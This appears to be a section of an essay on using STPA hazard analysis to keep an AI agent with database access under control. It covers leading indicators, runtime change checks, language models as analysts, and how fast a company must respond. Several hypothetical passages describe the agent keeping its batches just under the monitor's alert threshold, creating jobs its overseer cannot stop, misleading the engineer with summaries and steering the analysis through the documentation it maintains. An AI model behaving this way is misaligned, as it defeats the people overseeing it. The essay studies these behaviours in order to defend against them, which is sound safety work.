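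Defenders of standard STPA argue instead that the extra actions are unnecessary, because ordinary prompts could have raised all three changes. The longer table also adds work. Mylius asked the four questions about every control action in a model of an AI company and typically found several unsafe control actions for each. Thomas's tutorial also claims that a more formal fourth step could allow mathematical proofs that an analysis covers all relevant scenarios.

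A proof that starts from the unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the table can't cover an action that the table lacks. With STPA's ordinary prompts, the analyst finds a structure change only by asking about the right command and thinking about it in the right way, and then records the change as the cause of one particular failure. If the analyst instead lists the structure change as a control action, they can write a UCA for it and invert that UCA into a constraint that engineers can test whenever the structure changes. Defenders of STPA can still claim much of the credit, since the rest of the method stays the same.

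For the summaries, an ordinary rule about what E does is more useful than either side's approach. The table has included E's setting of access rules from the start, so the analyst can write "E loosens an access rule when she has not compared a sample of A's changes with customers' requests since the last rule change [H-2]". The company can log whether E made the comparison. A could still write misleading summaries, but E would have to look at some of the records herself before giving A more access.

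## Whether the analysis can be kept up to date

In the customer database example, the engineer must be able to stop everything that can change the database. This constraint protects customers only if someone checks it each time the control structure changes. The remaining dispute is whether, when the agent gains a new way to act, the company can notice, redo the affected part of the STPA and add any new safeguard before customers lose a service. STAMP already includes procedures for handling such changes, developed for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants.

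### How parts of a system fall out of step

Many accidents involve asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes to other parts. *Engineering a Safer World* gives several examples besides the helicopters over Iraq. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the Ariane 4's inertial reference software, although it flew a different trajectory. The new trajectory violated one of the software's assumptions, and the rocket failed shortly after launch. In 1998, operators lost contact with the SOHO spacecraft, partly because nobody had told them about a change to a procedure for its gyroscopes.

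Sometimes a device stays the same and only its use changes. The designers of pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults, lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, so the hazard analysis needed revisiting.

A could gain a new actuator in a similar way. If the company moves its list of scheduled jobs into D, A can create a job by editing a record, even though nobody has changed A, its tools or its permissions. An engineer who reviewed only changes to A would miss this new actuator.

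For planned changes, STAMP relies on management of change, a procedure in which engineers assess how each change would affect safety before making it. Leveson and Thomas apply this procedure to temporary changes too. They admit that companies often skip it, and recommend making someone responsible for enforcing it and finding out why people avoid it.

One reason is the amount of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Few companies would redo all of that for each new tool. STPA reduces the work by linking each hazard to its scenarios and each scenario to the design feature that prevents it, so engineers can find the entries that a change affects. Suppose they add a scheduled job (J) that issues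 one command, and give E a command to disable it. At the same ratios, these two control actions would add at most 8 unsafe control actions and 32 scenarios. The engineers would also have to check how J interacts with everything else that changes D.

This works if someone proposes the change. E might submit a form before giving A a new tool, but nobody submits one when A creates a job overnight. A company may also have fewer people looking for such changes once a system seems routine. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes the *Challenger* accident report, which found that several safety organisations had lost capacity after NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational.

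### Three leading indicators for the agent

Leveson and Thomas recommend using assumption-based leading indicators to catch unplanned changes. These are warning signs that an assumption behind the design or the safety analysis is false or becoming less reliable. Analysts derive them from the system's own control structure, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, not from a general list of danger signs.

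The main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft could fly at up to 600 knots, so they required it to work for aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that the other aircraft wouldn't thwart the escape with an abrupt manoeuvre. New types of aircraft, including uncrewed ones, could invalidate either assumption even if TCAS itself stayed the same.

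A control structure contains assumptions too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty, pilots following TCAS in a conflict, and airlines training them to do so. The Swiss control centre had not kept two controllers on duty at night for some time. One of the airlines had long failed to give the required training, and apparently nobody had taken responsibility for checking. Checking the staff rota or the training manual could have revealed the problem before the collision.

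Leveson and Thomas say that engineers should document each indicator's assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. The table lists these for the three structure changes in the database example. As before, the monitor (M) alerts E when more than 50 records change in a minute.

| Assumption | How to check it | When to check it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
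| E can stop everything that can change D | Compare D's list of accounts with write access, and the scheduler's list of jobs, with the list of things E can stop; look for changes under A's name when A has no open task | When an account or job appears, and every night | Suspend the account or job, add it to the control structure and analyse it |
| A does not adjust its work to avoid M's alerts | Check who reads the alerts; count A's batches of 40 to 50 records | At each reading, and weekly for the batches | Block A's access to the alerts, change the threshold and inspect A's recent repairs |
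| E has independent information when she sets access rules | Count the alerts she opens; check that she has compared a sample of A's changes with customers' requests | At each rule change, and monthly | Suspend any rules she has loosened since her last comparison until a second engineer reviews them |

The indicator for new actuators includes a search for changes made when A should be idle, which could reveal J even if J used A's password.

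The indicator for new sensors also covers the case in which A infers the threshold from E's stop commands without reading an alert. An unusually high number of batches just below 50 records would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that A had inferred the threshold, because some repairs naturally involve about 45 records.

**The indicator for influence** turns a gradual change into a number. Suppose E opens 90% of M's alerts in March, 40% in April and 5% in June. A company that had set a minimum of 50% would act in April. The indicator would also help with the slow drift that Carlucci and colleagues found using FRAM. It is still the weakest of the three, because E can open an alert without reading it properly.

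A warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and the company's plants had two explosions related to it. The designers of a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

People often explain away an unwelcome sign when acting on it would conflict with other goals, so Leveson and Thomas want companies to agree on the response before the sign appears. They add that an independent group may need to do the monitoring. At the database company, the monitor could be an engineer who isn't responsible for finishing repairs on time. A should not help run the checks, because it could then affect the evidence about its own access.

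The company can't use this method to monitor an assumption that nobody recorded. If the analysts never wrote down that records in D don't work as commands, no indicator will warn the company when someone moves the job list there. As a fallback, Leveson and Thomas treat any occurrence of a hazard as a reason to review the whole safety process, even if no loss follows. They acknowledge that this review may come too late to prevent a loss.

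Leveson also lists a newer method, Active STPA, for use during operations. She says in her lecture that Diogo Castilho validated it at a major international airline, but she gives no results. Even with results, we could learn little from an airline's experience about how quickly a company could notice a change made by software.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

Leading indicators detect a change after it has happened. Some engineers instead design self-adaptive systems to analyse each change before making it and reject the dangerous ones. *Runtime Safety Analysis for Safe Reconfiguration* (Priesterjahn, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2012) describes such a check for self-driving cars that form a convoy to save energy. A car's designers can't analyse every possible convoy in advance because they don't know which cars it will meet.

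When a car asks to join, it sends a description of its parts, the ways its structure can change, and how its faults spread. A risk analyser, which runs on one of the cars, then does the following:

1. It works out which structures the convoy could reach within a fixed number of changes.
2. For each structure, it calculates the probability of each hazard.
3. It multiplies each probability by a number for the severity of the resulting accident.
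4. If the highest risk is above the acceptable limit, the system blocks the change that would lead there.

In their example, a car has two speed sensors, each with a 5 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failing. If either fails, the car drives at the wrong speed, so the probability of that hazard is about 10⁻⁴. The car carries no passengers or cargo, so the severity of a collision is set at 1, and the risk is also about 10⁻⁴.

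In a convoy, the car also uses speed data from another vehicle, so the risk also depends on that vehicle's sensors. Suppose the other vehicle has two sensors that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and a fault in any of the four sensors is enough to cause the hazard. The risk then rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the acceptable limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the analyser rejects the connection before the cars connect.

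Some changes, such as switching away from a broken component, can't wait for permission. In Priesterjahn and colleagues' approach, the analyser therefore checks whether an optional change could be followed by an urgent one that leads to an unsafe structure. If so, the system blocks the optional change.

This would be useful for the database. Suppose D switches to a standby server if the main one fails, and E's command for disabling jobs works only on the main server. J would pass a check of the present structure because E can stop it today. But if the main server failed, J would keep running on the standby server, where E couldn't stop it. The permission service (P) should therefore refuse J until E's command works on both servers.

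Engineers don't have to list every final structure for this method, but they do have to model a lot beforehand:

- the parts of the system and their connections
- the rules by which the structure can change
- the faults in each part, their probabilities and how they spread
- the severity of each accident
- the highest acceptable risk

The main difficulty with A is writing the rules for change. Engineers can write a rule for a job that A creates through the company's scheduler. But if A asks one of E's colleagues to create the job, no rule describes the change, so the analyser misses the resulting structure.

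The risk calculation also needs probabilities. A manufacturer can estimate how often a speed sensor fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often an agent creates a harmful job. P could keep the useful part of the method, checking a change before allowing it, and replace the risk calculation with a yes-or-no constraint. P would refuse any job that E couldn't stop, however unlikely the job was to cause harm.

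This would also make the check faster. *Runtime Model-Based Safety Analysis of Self-Organizing Systems with S#* (Habermaier, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2015) describes a factory cell in which robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it, while carts carry the workpieces between them. If a drill breaks, the cell can give the job to another robot. The analysis searches for combinations of faults that could cause a hazard. Each fault adds at least one yes-or-no variable, so checking *n* faults together multiplies the number of states by 2^*n*, or 1,024 for ten faults.

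Habermaier and colleagues propose reducing the work by separating faults that the cell can compensate for, such as a broken drill, from those it can't, such as a cart going to the wrong robot. In their 2015 position paper, they considered fully automated analysis of this kind an open research question. P could instantly make the 20 comparisons needed to check whether E can stop each of 20 programs, but someone still has to analyse what J might do while it is running.

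### Language models as analysts

A language model could do that part of the work much faster than a team of engineers, but it is unclear how accurate it would be.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control structure diagram for an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and annotators familiar with STPA judged the results.

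| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios looks too high. The team had included hazards from other systems in the list it gave the model, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the system being analysed was an aircraft's brakes. Rejecting them lowers the score from 49 to 27 out of 50.

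Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their test was small and that the handbook's examples may have been in the model's training data. They also cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the outputs were correct. Newer models may do better, but a better score still wouldn't show how many dangers the model missed, because the test measures only how many of its suggestions were right. People also supplied the diagram, and if it doesn't show J, a model can answer correctly about every command in it and still miss the job. Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave updating an STPA from a running system's logs to future work.

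*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tests analyses in which the model also draws the control structure. Five models analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The most thorough averaged 183 unsafe control actions per system, and the least thorough averaged 45. The tool requires every model to answer all four STPA questions about each control action, so much of the difference probably comes from how many controllers and actions each model included. The models' analyses seem to differ most in the part that a change to the control structure would affect.

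When the researchers repeated the test with four of the models, each usually listed a similar number of unsafe control actions from run to run. A model can still leave out the same controller on every run.

They also had the tool analyse itself, then checked whether its analysis mentioned eight principles they had already derived for governing such a tool, such as logging every call to the model. The analysis mentioned all eight with a stronger pair of models and three with a weaker pair. However, the check was a keyword search, so it shows that a subject came up, not that the analysis was correct. Its agreement with a language model used as a second judge was only moderate, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

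If a company uses a language model to analyse an agent, the analyst and the agent are the same kind of system and may even run on the same model. This weakens the analysis because they may share blind spots. If the agent's model classifies a leftover script as harmless, a second copy reviewing the control structure will probably do the same.

Shared blind spots also lower the estimate of missed scenarios based on the overlap between two lists. If two teams each list 20 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or about 40. Two copies of the same model might have 18 in common, which would reduce the estimate to about 22 and make the analysis look nearly complete. The true total could still be 40, because the copies also miss many of the same scenarios.

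The other problem is that the agent can influence the analyst. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists as one of the tool's hazards a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If A maintains the company's technical documentation and the analyst reads it, A helps to decide what appears in the control structure. A could mislead the analyst unintentionally, just by failing to document a job. The analyst should therefore get the list of controllers from D's access records and the scheduler, not from anything A has written.

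A language model is still useful if the company limits its authority. An incomplete analysis can show that a change is unsafe but not that it is safe, so the company could let the model delay a job but not approve one. About a fifth of the unsafe control actions in the GPT-4o test were wrong or useless, so some delays would be unnecessary. Engineers would have to review the delays, but a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken approval.

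### How fast the company would have to respond

Suppose A creates J with a fault that makes every change wrong. The number of wrong changes depends on how fast J works and how long it runs before the company stops it:

wrong changes = changes per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to analyse + minutes to stop J)

In the earlier example, A could repair 400 records in a minute. The table compares three ways of finding J, assuming that J works continuously at the same speed. It also shows the effect of a counter in D that limits changes to 500 a day.

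| How the company finds and stops J | Total delay | Wrong changes without the counter | Wrong changes with the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic check suspends it | 1 second | About 7 | About 7 |
| A person reviews A's one-hour session 30 minutes after it ends | 90 minutes | 36,000 | 500 |
| A weekly audit finds it, and analysis takes two days | Up to 9 days | 5,184,000 | 4,500 |

The 30-minute figure comes from public descriptions of AI developers' monitoring that Carlucci and colleagues collected. Thirty minutes would be fast for a human reviewer, but in this example it would allow tens of thousands of errors. Halving it would still allow 30,000 errors, because most of the delay comes from the session itself. The audit would not work without the counter.

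*Engineering a Safer World* points out that every control loop has delays, and that a control system can't perform better than the channel that supplies its measurements. If feedback will arrive too late, the controller has to act in advance. Leveson and Thomas use "shaping actions" for measures that prevent an assumption from failing, and "hedging actions" for measures that prepare for its failure. Having P refuse any job that E can't stop is a shaping action. The counter is a hedging action, because it limits the harm from a job that P has missed.

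The analysis therefore doesn't have to keep pace with the agent, as long as the company has an automatic check that detects a new job and suspends it within seconds. J can't change any records while it is suspended, so engineers can take two days to analyse it without adding to the number of wrong changes.

Suspending a job can also be dangerous. If some records go wrong every night and J was meant to repair them, a two-day delay leaves customers with two nights of errors. The company would then need a decision before the next night or another way to make the repairs, perhaps by having E approve each batch. Analysts can list "P suspends J when live services depend on its repairs" as an unsafe control action in the STPA table.

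A company can keep the analysis up to date for changes that pass through a scheduler or a permission service, in the sense that nothing new runs until someone has considered it. This works less well for a new source of information. If A has learned M's threshold, blocking its access to the alerts won't make it forget, so E also has to change the threshold and inspect the repairs A made in the meantime.

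Influence over E has no clear starting point, and a monthly indicator could take weeks to reveal it. During that time, E may loosen several access rules based on misleading summaries. A faster language model wouldn't help, because it would speed up only the analysis, and the delay is in noticing the problem. The earlier rule would limit the damage, because it requires E to compare a sample of A's changes with customers' requests before she loosens access. If the indicator later shows that she has become too dependent on the summaries, the company can use the date of her last comparison to decide how far back to look.

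Success can make these measures harder to maintain. Leveson and Thomas observe that people lower their estimate of a risk after a period with few losses, even if nothing has become safer, and then start to break their own rules. If every suspended job proves harmless for six months, E's colleagues will probably ask P to stop suspending jobs.

A company can test its response without waiting for an accident. An engineer could create a harmless job that isn't in the control structure diagram and record when the company notices the job, suspends it and updates the analysis. If the job is still running a week later, the company can't rely on the diagram.
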